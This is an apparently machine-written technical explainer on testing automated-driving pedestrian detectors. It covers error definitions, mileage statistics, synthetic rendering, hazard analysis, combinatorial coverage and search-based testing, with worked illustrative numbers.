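# Finding misclassifications in automated-driving perception with synthetic images and search-based testing

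## What is tested, and why recorded road data is not enough

An automated vehicle must identify what is around it before it can decide how to drive. In many designs, a neural network does part of this work by detecting objects in camera images. Such a component is called a perception function, which is software that turns sensor data into objects, classes and positions. To test it, engineers give it images and compare its output with the correct answer for each image, called the ground truth.

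A perception network learns from a large set of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, cars and lane lines. A training program compares the network's output with those marks and adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time until the two mostly agree, so nobody writes down the rule by which the network recognises a person. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) pointed out in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* that the specification of such a function sits in its training data. They added that the usual checks on critical software, such as coding rules and measures of how much code the tests have run, give no useful insight into a large table of learned numbers. Safety assessment therefore depends mostly on giving the network images and checking its output.

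### One street, three errors

Take an invented example, a pedestrian detector for a collision-avoidance system; all its numbers are illustrative. One forward camera takes 30 images a second. For each image the network returns a set of boxes, and each box has a position, a size, a class such as "person" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car brakes for a person in its path if the score is at least 0.5. (Some networks assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, with the same kinds of error.)

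A car is driving at 50 km/h down a city street at dusk. Ahead, a man pushes a bicycle across the road, a child steps out from behind a parked van, and a bus shelter carries a life-size poster of a runner. The ground truth is two people at two positions and nobody at the shelter.

Suppose the network detects the man but classifies him as a cyclist. The motion-prediction software then predicts that he will ride along the street at cycling speed. He is actually walking across it, so the car may plan a path through the place where he will be.

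Suppose next that the child gets a score of 0.35. That is below the threshold, so the braking system does not respond to the child. This is a missed detection, a person taken for background, and the harm depends on how long it lasts. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If the child comes into view at 25 metres, the car has about four metres to spare. It travels almost half a metre between images, so ten misses in a row, a third of a second, use up the margin.

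The runner on the poster may score 0.8, and the car then brakes hard with no one in its way. Stopping unnecessarily is also a hazard. In October 2025, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the right lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* attributes the stop to a routing error, not misread images, but a car that brakes for a poster creates the same problem for the traffic behind it. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would detect the child, but it would also cause more posters to be detected as people.

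Testers use "misclassification" broadly enough to cover all three errors, because in each one the network gives the wrong class to something in the image, and "background" counts as a class. Which errors matter depends on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which the manufacturer intends the vehicle to drive itself. If the domain excludes snow and the network misses an object in a snowstorm, the fault lies with whatever should have prevented the vehicle from driving itself in snow.

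### Driving until the numbers are good enough

The obvious way to test all this is to drive a lot and count what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. Call the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile F. The chance of getting through a mile without one is then R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the confidence C with which its owner can claim a reliability of at least R is

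C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. With C at 95%, the top of the fraction is about −3.0 and the bottom is almost exactly −F, which gives 275 million miles without a death. At the human rate, one would expect three deaths in that distance, and the chance of seeing none is about 5%. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

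That figure is a lower bound because it assumes the fleet never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require about 96 observed deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. The required distance also depends on the confidence level and the human benchmark. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the formula gives about 64 million failure-free miles. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the figure that the RAND report used. But NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that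 held, the failure-free requirement at 95% confidence would rise to about 303 million miles, because a lower human death rate takes more miles to match.

Ten years later, one fleet has nearly covered that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, but those miles include fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists, among others, a San Francisco collision involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, which killed one person, and an Arizona crash in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either. But the benchmark of 1.09 counts deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like count has to include both. With two deaths, Kalra and Paddock's more general formula requires about 580 million miles. This is somewhat harsh on Waymo,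 because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while this count sets each death against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one.

By the same arithmetic, a few million miles can be enough for injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent as deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, compared 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. Waymo's own figure, over its longer record, is 82%. Road miles can therefore settle some safety questions, and it is out of date to cite the 2016 report as proof that driving shows nothing.

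However, they settle them late and for the whole car. Nearly all of Waymo's evidence comes from vehicles already carrying passengers, while a developer needs evidence before release. The formula also assumes one fixed R, but Waymo pools its miles over many software versions, and a retrained network is, strictly speaking, a new function with no recorded miles. A crash count is also weak evidence about perception. The freeway crash above had nothing to do with the camera, and if a detector overlooks a child who happens to step back onto the pavement, no crash database will record the error.

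### Labelled recordings

Testers can learn more by having people label recorded images than by counting crashes. The labels reveal every miss in those images, whether or not it hurt anybody, and one drive yields thousands of test cases. Most testing of perception functions begins this way. It works well for ordinary scenes but runs into problems with the scenes that matter most.

Recorded road data is not enough partly because some important scenes are rare. Suppose the recording cars meet a child stepping out from behind a van at dusk once in 50,000 miles (again an illustrative number). The mileage formula also works for encounters: showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of such children takes about 300 separate encounters without a miss. That means about 15 million miles of recording for one kind of scene, and testing whether a grey coat is harder to detect than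 a red one would take more. Three hundred frames from one video cannot replace the separate encounters, because they all show the same child in the same coat.

Waiting for a critical scene to occur on the road is slow, and staging one is often not acceptable. Burton and colleagues gave children who suddenly appear on the road and cars close to losing their grip as examples of events that a system must handle correctly but that the data underrepresent, either because they seldom happen or because collecting them would be an unacceptable risk. Using a dummy on a test track helps a little, but it yields only a few dozen variants of one approach, usually against an empty background. A dummy on bare asphalt may also be much easier to detect than a child between a van and a row of shop windows.

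Recorded images also have to be labelled. An hour of video from the example camera contains 108,000 images, and labelling them at one minute each would take 1,800 hours, about a year of one person's working time. Teams therefore label only a selection. If they use a detector to pick out the images that contain pedestrians, the labellers may never see the pedestrians it misses, which are the ones the test is meant to find.

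Recordings also cover only the places and seasons in which the recording vehicles drove. Waymo notes that the cities behind its safety figures have no appreciable snowfall, so those hundreds of millions of miles provide almost no information about driving in snow.

### Making the scene instead of waiting for it

A synthetic image is one that a computer generates from a scene description, a reconstruction of a real place or a generative model. In the simplest version, a tester specifies a street, a van, a child 1.1 metres tall in a grey coat and a sun two degrees above the horizon, and rendering software like that used in video games computes what the camera would record. Because the software placed the child, it can also output which pixels belong to her, so the image comes with its ground truth. The test puts no real child in danger, and the tester can change only one thing at a time, such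 as lowering the sun by a degree or moving the van half a metre. This is practically impossible with recordings, because two recorded dusk scenes differ in many ways. If the detector finds the child in one synthetic image and misses her in the next, the tester knows which change caused the miss.

Testing every combination of scene parameters soon becomes impractical. Eight parameters (distance, sun height, coat colour and so on) with ten values each make 100 million combinations, which would take more than three years to run at one second per image. Search-based testing instead uses an optimisation algorithm to choose each new scene based on the results so far. Suppose the child's confidence score is 0.9 at noon, 0.7 at dusk, and 0.6 at dusk with the van a little closer. The algorithm tries more scenes in that direction until the score falls below 0.5, which counts as a failure. The quantity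 it minimises, here the confidence score, is called the fitness function, and the success of the search depends a good deal on how well it is chosen.

A search of this kind finds failures with far fewer images than blind sampling would need, if the scores change smoothly enough to guide it. It cannot directly give a failure rate, because it runs most of its scenes near failures it has already found. If it runs 500 scenes and finds 40 misses, that does not mean the detector misses 8% of children on the road.

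### The price of a computed image

Burton and colleagues (2017) set out the conditions under which such images may count as safety evidence. They considered a system much like the pedestrian detector, a network that finds objects in camera images for a self-driving car's collision-avoidance system, and asked what a safety case for it would look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim in their safety case was that the remaining risk from the detector's "functional insufficiencies" is acceptable. These are failures in which no part has broken and the software runs as built, but the answer is wrong. They judged that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, did not address such failures well.

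They supported that claim with five others. The training data must reflect the environment in which the car will drive, and the network must cope when that environment changes, as clothing and vehicles do over the years. The network must behave uniformly across critical situations. It must also tolerate differences between the computers used in training and those in the car, and changes to the car itself, such as a new lens or a camera mounted a little higher. Road recordings from one vehicle model in one year can support only some of these claims. They thought no single kind of evidence, including test driving, would support all five, so they proposed a mixture that included checks on the coverage of the training data, estimates of the network's uncertainty, comparison with radar while the car is driving, and tests of the finished network with carefully selected inputs.

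Burton and colleagues thought synthetic images might play a role in these last tests, since such images can look realistic and come with labels. But they observed that using them adds an assumption to the safety case, namely that results from synthetic data are representative of the environment where the car operates. They therefore asked for a combination of synthetic, real and altered real images, together with a detailed analysis of how the network responds internally to each type.

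This representativeness assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose the example detector finds the child in 990 of 1,000 rendered dusk scenes. That result applies to real streets only if the assumption holds. The renderer may leave out the grain that a real camera adds in poor light, which makes the child easier to find than in reality, so the safety case overstates how well the detector works. Or the renderer may give her coat a plastic sheen that no real coat has, and the engineers take a month to fix a weakness that doesn't occur with real children. The first error is the dangerous one, and engineers can't detect it from a list of passed tests. Checking the assumption requires real images of comparable scenes, so synthetic testing reduces the need for recordings without removing it.

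Burton and colleagues offered an argument and ran no experiments, and they said their example was not a complete safety case. Their paper gives good reasons to write the assumption down, but it gives developers no way to measure whether the assumption holds for a particular renderer and network.

In the talk *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Heinzemann, then a Bosch engineer, reviewed existing methods and concluded that testing these networks requires several diverse test sets, each with its own purpose. The developer of the pedestrian detector therefore has to decide what to generate, how to search through it, and what a result proves. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a set of dusk scenes that an algorithm selected because the detector fails on them is excellent for finding out what to repair, but almost useless for estimating how often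 the car will miss a child.

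## Define the error and the range of situations to test

Before generating any images, the developer of the pedestrian detector needs a rule that marks a single image as passed or failed, and a list of the situations where it applies. Both should be based on what the car has to do on the road rather than on benchmark scores. Gauerhof (2024) points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the method that scores best on a benchmark may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the requirements.

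### From braking to a rule for one image

A collision-avoidance system should brake when the car is about to hit a person and at no other time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) turns this requirement into numerical ones for SMIRK, a prototype from a Swedish research project that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. The team identified two hazards. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, though the driver can still brake. They rated braking for something that isn't a person as slightly less severe, but the driver cannot counteract it.

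SMIRK defines "about to hit" by the time to collision, which is the distance to the person divided by the closing speed, with a limit of four seconds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, that is a distance of 78 metres. Most of the requirements apply within 80 metres, where the detector has to find 93% of pedestrians and may produce at most one false detection per thousand images. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians.

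The example car drives at 50 km/h, so four seconds is about 56 metres. It needs 21 metres to stop, but braking later than that still makes the impact less severe, so close pedestrians matter too. A first version of the rule, with illustrative limits, looks like this:

- An image counts as a pedestrian test if a person is in the car's lane or within 2 metres of it, 5 to 55 metres ahead, with at least half of the body visible.
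- It passes if the network returns a box with the class "person", a confidence score of at least 0.5, and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box.
- Any image fails if the network returns a "person" box with a score of 0.5 or more in that zone where there is no person.

The last line needs images without people, including some with posters and shop-window dummies. Zendel (2017) argued that test data should mix positive, border and negative cases. "Person" also needs a definition, and here it includes a man pushing a bicycle. Gauerhof's motivating accidents include a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car ran over a pedestrian pushing her bike.

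### What the limits do

The overlap in the second line is usually measured as intersection over union, which is the area both boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

Suppose the example camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A child 1.1 metres tall and 0.4 metres wide, 25 metres away, then fills a box of 44 by 16 pixels. If the network draws a box of the right size but 5 pixels too far left, the two boxes share 11 of the 21 columns they cover together, an overlap of 0.52, and the image passes. At 6 pixels, they share 10 of 22, an overlap of 0.45, and the image fails. Six pixels at that distance correspond to 15 centimetres on the street, and the car should brake in either case.

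The same limit can also be too lenient. If the box moves up by 14 pixels, the overlap is still 0.52 and the image passes. But many systems estimate distance from the point where the box meets the road, and on a flat road such a system would place the child 33 metres away instead of 25. SMIRK has a separate requirement that the detector locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and the rule for this example needs a similar one.

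The SMIRK team ran into the first problem. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows boxes with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4 that counted as false detections, even though braking for the people inside them would have been right. The problem was worst for distant children. At 80 metres, the example child is only 5 pixels wide, so a sideways error of 2 pixels is enough to make the detection count as false.

The table applies three versions of the rule to the same six invented images of the child.

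| Visible share | Score | Overlap | Rule as above | Overlap limit 0.3 | Visibility limit 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.81 | pass | pass | pass |
| 100% | 0.74 | 0.42 | fail | pass | fail |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.58 | pass | pass | pass |
| 55% | 0.35 | 0.60 | fail | fail | fail |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.38 | not counted | not counted | fail |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.55 | not counted | not counted | fail |
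| Failures | | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The network's output is identical in all three columns, yet the failure rate runs from 25% to 67%.

Visibility limits can greatly affect test results. In SMIRK's internal tests, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians overall but only 78% of those whose bounding box touched the edge of the image. These pedestrians appeared in only 778 of the 139,526 test images but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. A rule excluding them would have removed almost nine tenths of the misses without any change to the network.

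It is therefore better to derive the visibility limit from the braking problem. If the child walks out from behind the van at 1.5 metres per second, she goes from a quarter visible to half visible in about 0.07 seconds. In that time the camera takes two images and the car travels one metre. The car has four metres to spare, so a limit of 50% seems tolerable for her. The same limit would be bad for someone who stands half hidden at the edge of the lane for several seconds.

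The confidence threshold is also part of the rule, and the tester should fix it before the test. The SMIRK team chose 0.448 because it gave one false detection per thousand images on their development data. On new data containing cones and spheres that the network had never seen, the rate was 4.2 per thousand. They then added a second network that rejects unfamiliar images. This reduced false detections on the final verification data from 2.1 to 0.15 per thousand, but raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the 7% limit. Whether this was a good trade depends on how one weighs false detections against misses.

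The harm of a miss depends on how long it lasts, so SMIRK's requirements also state that in 99% of runs of five successive images, the detector may miss at most one image. To check this, testers have to record which images belong to the same approach.

### Turning the driving domain into parameters

The next step is to describe the situations. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues treat the operational design domain as a set of variables, each with a permitted range or set of values: time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, weather sunny, cloudy or rainy, and distance to the pedestrian between a minimum and a maximum. A situation combines one value from each variable.

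This gives a good first list, but it tends to contain what people think of when they describe driving. Cameras have trouble with other things too, such as a lamp reflected in a wet road. Hazard analysis is a way of finding these. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted a method that the chemical industry used to look for ways a plant could go wrong. They did it in five steps:

1. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects, enters a camera and becomes data for an algorithm, and information can get lost at every stage.
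2. They divided this flow into seven "locations", among them light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, and the camera's optics and electronics.
3. They gave each location parameters, 52 in all. Those of the medium include its transparency and the particles in it.
4. They chose 17 guide words that describe a deviation, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "in front of" and "faster".
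5. They went through all 884 pairs of parameter and guide word and asked what each could mean in a scene, what it would do to the image, and how that could mislead an algorithm.

The work took a year, and at least three people covered each location. It produced 947 entries, since one pair can have several meanings. For example, "more" applied to the intensity of a light source means the scene has too much light and lit objects are overexposed.

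In the example, applying "part of" to an object gives the child half hidden by the van. Applying "less" to the exposure gives a dark image in which a grey coat merges with the wall behind it. "Particles" in the medium give fog and spray. Most pairs will produce nothing relevant to this car, so the list needs filtering. Six experts went through the checklist for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. They judged 552 entries irrelevant and 106 impossible to determine from the images alone, and kept 289.

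Zendel and colleagues then checked whether the checklist entries correspond to difficult image areas. Experts marked hazard areas in three public stereo datasets, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on them. The error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times that of the whole image. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the effect came from what the marked areas contained. Results on KITTI, the only dataset of road scenes, were erratic because much of the ground truth was missing. The experiment also tested stereo matching, not pedestrian detection, so it supports the checklist as a source of ideas more than as a ranking of what causes errors in a neural network.

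The same exercise showed that the public datasets contained only 34, 57 and 76 of the 289 relevant hazards. Zendel and colleagues did not consider the list final, and by 2023 it had grown to over 1,000 entries, according to the thesis *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

With both sources, the example ends up with eight scene parameters. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has four values.

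| Scene parameter | Values | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 10, 20, 35, 55 m | braking need |
| Person | child, adult, adult pushing a bicycle, wheelchair user | driving domain |
| Sun height | 6° below the horizon; 2°, 15°, 45° above | driving domain |
| Weather | clear, overcast, rain, light fog | driving domain |
| Visible share of the body | 100%, 80%, 65%, 50% | hazard analysis |
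| Coat | grey, black, red, patterned | hazard analysis |
| Background | plain wall, shop window, parked cars, hedge | hazard analysis |
| Lens | clean, raindrops, dirt, condensation | hazard analysis |

### Ranges, dependencies and omissions

Both ends of a range need a reason. The 55 metres come from the time to collision. The lowest sun height, 6° below the horizon, follows from a decision that the car may drive at dusk. If the domain includes night driving, the list needs another sun height, plus street lamps and headlights.

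Some combinations of values cannot occur. If the table listed both time of day and sun height, a program could combine midnight with a low sun. The simplest remedy is to leave out the redundant parameter, so the table lists only sun height. Where both parameters are needed, the tester writes a constraint that rules out the impossible combinations. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch did this in a model of a child crossing an intersection, which had ten parameters and 11,520 combinations. Requiring wet and icy roads to always show reflections removed 2,304 of them.

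Constraints should only remove situations that are impossible or outside the domain. Fog with the sun at 45° is unusual, but it happens, so it should stay in the test range. Its frequency matters when estimating failure rates. If fog hides everything beyond 40 metres, an image with a child placed at 55 metres does not show the child. The tester has to set a minimum visibility for the domain, or the results will include "misses" that no camera could have avoided.

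Omissions are harder to notice, because coverage figures include only the listed parameters. The SMIRK team took their pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children were boys and all the road workers were men, so they could not test the system on girls or female road workers. They also limited the system to upright people, but they stated that exclusion explicitly. Gauerhof argues more broadly that a thorough specification of a perception function is hard to write because the environment is complex and changes over time.

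Letting everything that is not on the list vary at random can reduce the number of extra tests needed if a parameter is added later. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues had a set of 420 road layouts when they remembered a parameter they had forgotten, road friction, with four values. If every existing test had used normal friction, they needed 63 more tests to pair the other three values with every value of the other parameters. When they instead assigned friction at random in the existing tests, nine out of ten attempts needed no more tests, and the other missed a single pair.

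### Grids, random images and even spacing

A full grid over eight parameters with four values each contains 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Testing them all takes 18 hours at one second per image, which is feasible, but 45 days at one minute per image. Each extra parameter with four values multiplies the time by four. *Deep Nets* (2018) argues more generally that datasets would have to become exponentially large to match the combinations found in real images.

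Grids also repeat tests. If only distance and sun height affect the detector, the grid contains just 16 different cases, each tested 4,096 times, and it never includes a sun height of 5° or a distance of 27 metres.

Random sampling draws each parameter independently, so 1,000 images contain 1,000 different distances. It is easy to run and easy to analyse, but it is bad at finding small regions. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free miles. If failures fill a share p of the space, the chance that n random images contain at least one is

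1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance of finding the weakness is 63%, so in more than a third of such tests all 1,000 images pass. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 images. If the detector has two separate weaknesses of that size, 1,000 images reveal both only about 40% of the time. If a weakness fills 0.01% of the space, the chance of finding it with 1,000 images is under 10%.

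Random points also clump, leaving some areas crowded and others empty. Low-discrepancy sequences spread points more evenly by repeatedly dividing the largest gaps. For one parameter scaled from 0 to 1, the sequence runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, so the values cover the range about equally well wherever the tester stops. For several parameters, the Halton sequence repeatedly divides the first parameter's range into halves, the second's into thirds, the third's into fifths, and so on through the prime numbers. These sequences suit numerical parameters such as distance and sun height. They help less with categories such as coat pattern, and their advantage over random sampling shrinks as parameters are added. A region covering only 0.1% of the range can still easily lie between the points.

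### Covering pairs and triples

A covering array takes another route. It gives up on testing every complete combination, and instead makes sure that every combination of values for any two parameters appears in at least one image. With three parameters of two values each, four images are enough instead of eight:

| Image | Sun | Coat | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | high | grey | dry |
| 2 | high | red | wet |
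| 3 | low | grey | wet |
| 4 | low | red | dry |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, but the set has no image with a low sun, a red coat and a wet road.

The running example has eight parameters with four values each. That gives 28 pairs of parameters with 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs each, or 448 value pairs to cover. One image covers 28 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so at least 448 / 28 = 16 images are needed. A set of exactly 16 is possible only with five or fewer four-value parameters, so eight parameters take a few more images, perhaps 24 from a typical tool. For triples, there are 56 groups of three parameters with 64 combinations each, or 3,584 triples. One image covers 56, so at least 64 images are needed, and again a real set will be larger.

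Tools usually build such sets greedily, adding whichever image covers the most missing pairs. Testers have to enter constraints that rule out impossible images beforehand, because deleting such an image afterwards also removes up to 28 pairs, some of which may appear in no other image.

Gladisch and colleagues ran the open-source tool PICT on their intersection model, which had 9,216 combinations left after the wet-road constraint. PICT covered all 321 pairs with 21 tests and all triples with 73. It needed 210 tests for groups of four and 4,393 for groups of eight. They then drew 21 tests at random, 100 times, and these missed about 28 pairs on average. Fifty random tests missed about three, and even 100 sometimes missed one or two. On a larger model of roads and lanes with 1.8 trillion combinations, 420 tests covered every pair.

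To cover every pair of values, a test plan needs at least as many scenarios as the product of its two largest numbers of values, which also gives a quick check on published plans. For its system tests, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reduces 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios and describes them as covering every pair. But the plan has six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles, which make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. The printed list contains 21. Some gaps may be deliberate, since a person walking along the roadside parallel to the car is not on a collision course, but the text lists no such exclusions. The plan also repeats every scenario with its numbers shifted at random by up to 10%, which is an easy way to test values between the fixed ones.

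### Measuring the gaps in existing data

Coverage can also show what a recorded dataset lacks. For Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street images, Gladisch and colleagues treated each of the 34 label classes as a parameter with two values, present or absent. The 2,307 training images contained 89.8% of the possible pairs of values, and the 464 validation images contained 82.9%. The validation set had no tunnels, so it cannot be used to test how a network performs on them. The 10,557 images they used from A2D2, another driving dataset, had 96.4% coverage.

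Three Cityscapes labels, including the one for the recording car itself, have the same value in every training image. They account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them coverage would be about 98%. The list of gaps therefore needs some manual checking, because some gaps don't need to be filled. For example, there is no need to collect street images without the recording car's bonnet. The classes also don't describe weather or light, so a dataset could reach 100% coverage even if every image was taken on a sunny afternoon.

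Unlabelled recordings make this harder. In *CLIPping the Limits*, Rigoll, Adolph and colleagues (2024) searched 8,012 driving images with plain-text prompts such as "snow", using a network that matches pictures with text. They added a method that automatically decides where the relevant results end. For snow, it found 869 of 1,000 images, and 96% of its results were correct. For rain, it returned 442 images, of which 363 were correct, although the collection has 1,000 rain images. A tester who relied on that count would underestimate the number of rain images by more than half and might spend money collecting more.

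Moustafa and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, check for each situation whether the detector meets its target with sufficient probability. If not, the cause may be too little test data or a real weakness. Suppose the target is to find 95% of children in grey coats at dusk, and the detector finds 8 out of 10. A detector that just meets the target would do that badly about 9% of the time, so the tester needs more images. If the detector under test finds 800 out of 1,000, the weakness is almost certainly real, and more test images are unnecessary. The paper presents a concept without experiments, so it is unclear how much work this takes with dozens of parameters.

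### How far coverage goes

In a complete pairwise set, every listed pair of values appears in at least one test image. If the detector fails whenever a grey coat appears with a low sun, the set will include that failure, whereas 24 random images would miss the pair about a fifth of the time. Even if the detector passes every test, it may still fail on the other 65,512 combinations or at an unlisted value, such as a sun height of 5°. One image per pair is also weak evidence if the coat and sun cause a miss only in some streets.

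The case for testing combinations of no more than two conditions comes from ordinary software. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of spacecraft and medical programs in which many errors came from one input or from two inputs together. They measured the size of their test sets and which pairs the sets covered, but did not test whether the sets reveal more errors in a detector. A neural network has no lines of code that combine two conditions, so it is not obvious that the finding applies to it.

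*TestifAI* (2026) uses results from pairs of simultaneous image disturbances to predict how networks perform under three or four, with less than 7% aggregate error on five vision and language benchmarks. This suggests that testing pairs is mostly enough to predict average behaviour, but a small failure region has little effect on an average. *ICCV Daily 2023*, RSIP Vision's report from a computer-vision conference, describes a method that found an image classifier failing systematically on "rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forest", a combination of about five attributes. In the running example, a particular combination of five values fills 1/1,024 of the space, so 24 images would include it about 2% of the time.

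Moustafa and colleagues suggest raising the order only for the safety-critical combinations. In the example, the tester could cover every combination of distance, person, sun height and visible share, which takes at least 4⁴ = 256 images, and just all pairs that involve other parameters. This seems a sensible use of a limited budget, but the tester has to know which parameters are critical.

*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a survey, reports that combinatorial testing achieves better coverage, search-based testing finds crashes more efficiently, and combining the two works well. The SMIRK team similarly based its safety evidence on systematic grids and regarded search as a later addition for pinpointing weaknesses.

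## Choose how to produce realistic test images

The test plan for the pedestrian detector now contains lines such as "child, grey coat, half visible, 20 metres, sun at 2°, raindrops on the lens". Each line has to become an image that resembles what the car's camera would record. Engineers can build and render a virtual scene, alter a recorded image, reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, or create an image with a generative model. These methods differ in how many details the tester decides and how many a trained model fills in. For a test, that often matters more than how good the picture looks, because a tester who asked for a child at 20 metres has to be sure that the image shows a child at that distance.

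### Rendering a scene

A renderer computes an image from a description of surfaces, materials, lights and a camera. The surfaces usually consist of small triangles, and the materials define how the surfaces reflect light.

Rasterisation works through the triangles one by one. The program first projects each corner onto the image. With a focal length of f pixels, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead lands f·X/Z pixels from the centre. The program then finds the pixels that the triangle covers, keeps the nearest surface for each pixel, and computes a colour from the material and the lights. Graphics cards can render a whole image this way dozens of times a second, which is why games use rasterisation. Its weak point is indirect light, because shadows, reflections and light that bounces off a nearby wall depend on other surfaces. Game engines approximate these effects.

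Path tracing instead starts at each pixel and follows a ray of light backwards into the scene, bouncing it in a random direction at each surface until it reaches a light source or leaves the scene. The pixel's colour is the average of many such paths. Soft shadows and reflections need no special treatment, but the method is slow. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with 256 paths per pixel and five bounces per path takes about 2.7 billion steps, or 27 seconds at 100 million steps a second (illustrative numbers). Too few paths leave grain, and halving the grain takes four times as many paths. Many programs therefore stop early and smooth the grain with a filter, which can also remove real detail, such as part of a distant child.

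The two methods should differ most at dusk. With the sun 6° below the horizon, light reaches the child only from the sky, the shop window behind her and the side of the van. A simple engine that adds the same faint light everywhere may make the gap behind the van too bright and the child too easy to detect. On an open road at noon, the two methods may give nearly the same image. Producing the full grid of scenes takes hours or weeks, depending on the method.

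Both methods let the tester control every scene parameter. Some renderers also compute how the image changes with each parameter, which helps a search.

A renderer can show anything that someone has modelled, but modelling is expensive. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, points out that synthetic datasets therefore keep rearranging the same objects, whereas most scenes in real recordings are unique. If a tester has 12 models of children, 10,000 images still show only 12 children. Rendered surfaces also tend to be too clean. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset of synthetic traffic signs, uses a generative network for the dirt and wear on the signs and conventional modelling for the scene. A similar combination could put mud on the van while the tester still controls its position.

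### Simulating the camera

A renderer often computes the light that a perfect pinhole camera would receive. The car's camera changes that light in several steps before the network gets an image:

1. The lens spreads each point of light into a small spot and bends the colours by slightly different amounts, which puts coloured fringes on sharp edges (chromatic aberration). Drops and dirt on the glass also belong here.
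2. During the exposure, the sensor collects light for a short time, so moving things smear. In 20 milliseconds, a child crossing at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 centimetres, which is about 1 pixel at 25 metres and 3 pixels at 10 metres. The length of the exposure also affects whether the sky turns pure white or the gap behind the van turns black.
3. The sensor converts light particles into a signal, and their number varies at random. If a pixel receives N particles on average, the typical fluctuation is √N. The electronics add more noise.
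4. Colour processing fills in missing colours, because each pixel in most cameras records only red, green or blue. It then corrects for the colour of the light and squeezes the brightness range into 256 levels, along a "gamma" curve that gives dark areas more of those levels.
5. Compression, if the system uses it, discards fine detail in small blocks, typically 8 by 8 pixels. The example child at 25 metres is only two such blocks wide.

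Noise is one reason these steps matter. Suppose that at dusk a pixel on the grey coat receives 100 light particles and a pixel on the wall behind it receives 130. Each number fluctuates by 10 or 11, so the difference between coat and wall is about three times the noise. At noon, with a hundred times as much light, it is nearly thirty times the noise. A render without noise shows the coat's outline equally clearly in both cases. The network combines many pixels, so this much noise does not hide the child completely, but the network may pass a test without noise and fail on the same scene with the real camera. Hagn reports that the score of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, fell as the variance of the added noise increased.

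Leaving out camera effects can also produce failures that would not occur on the road. Hagn describes the edges in untreated renders as unrealistically sharp, and a network trained on real photographs has not been trained on such edges.

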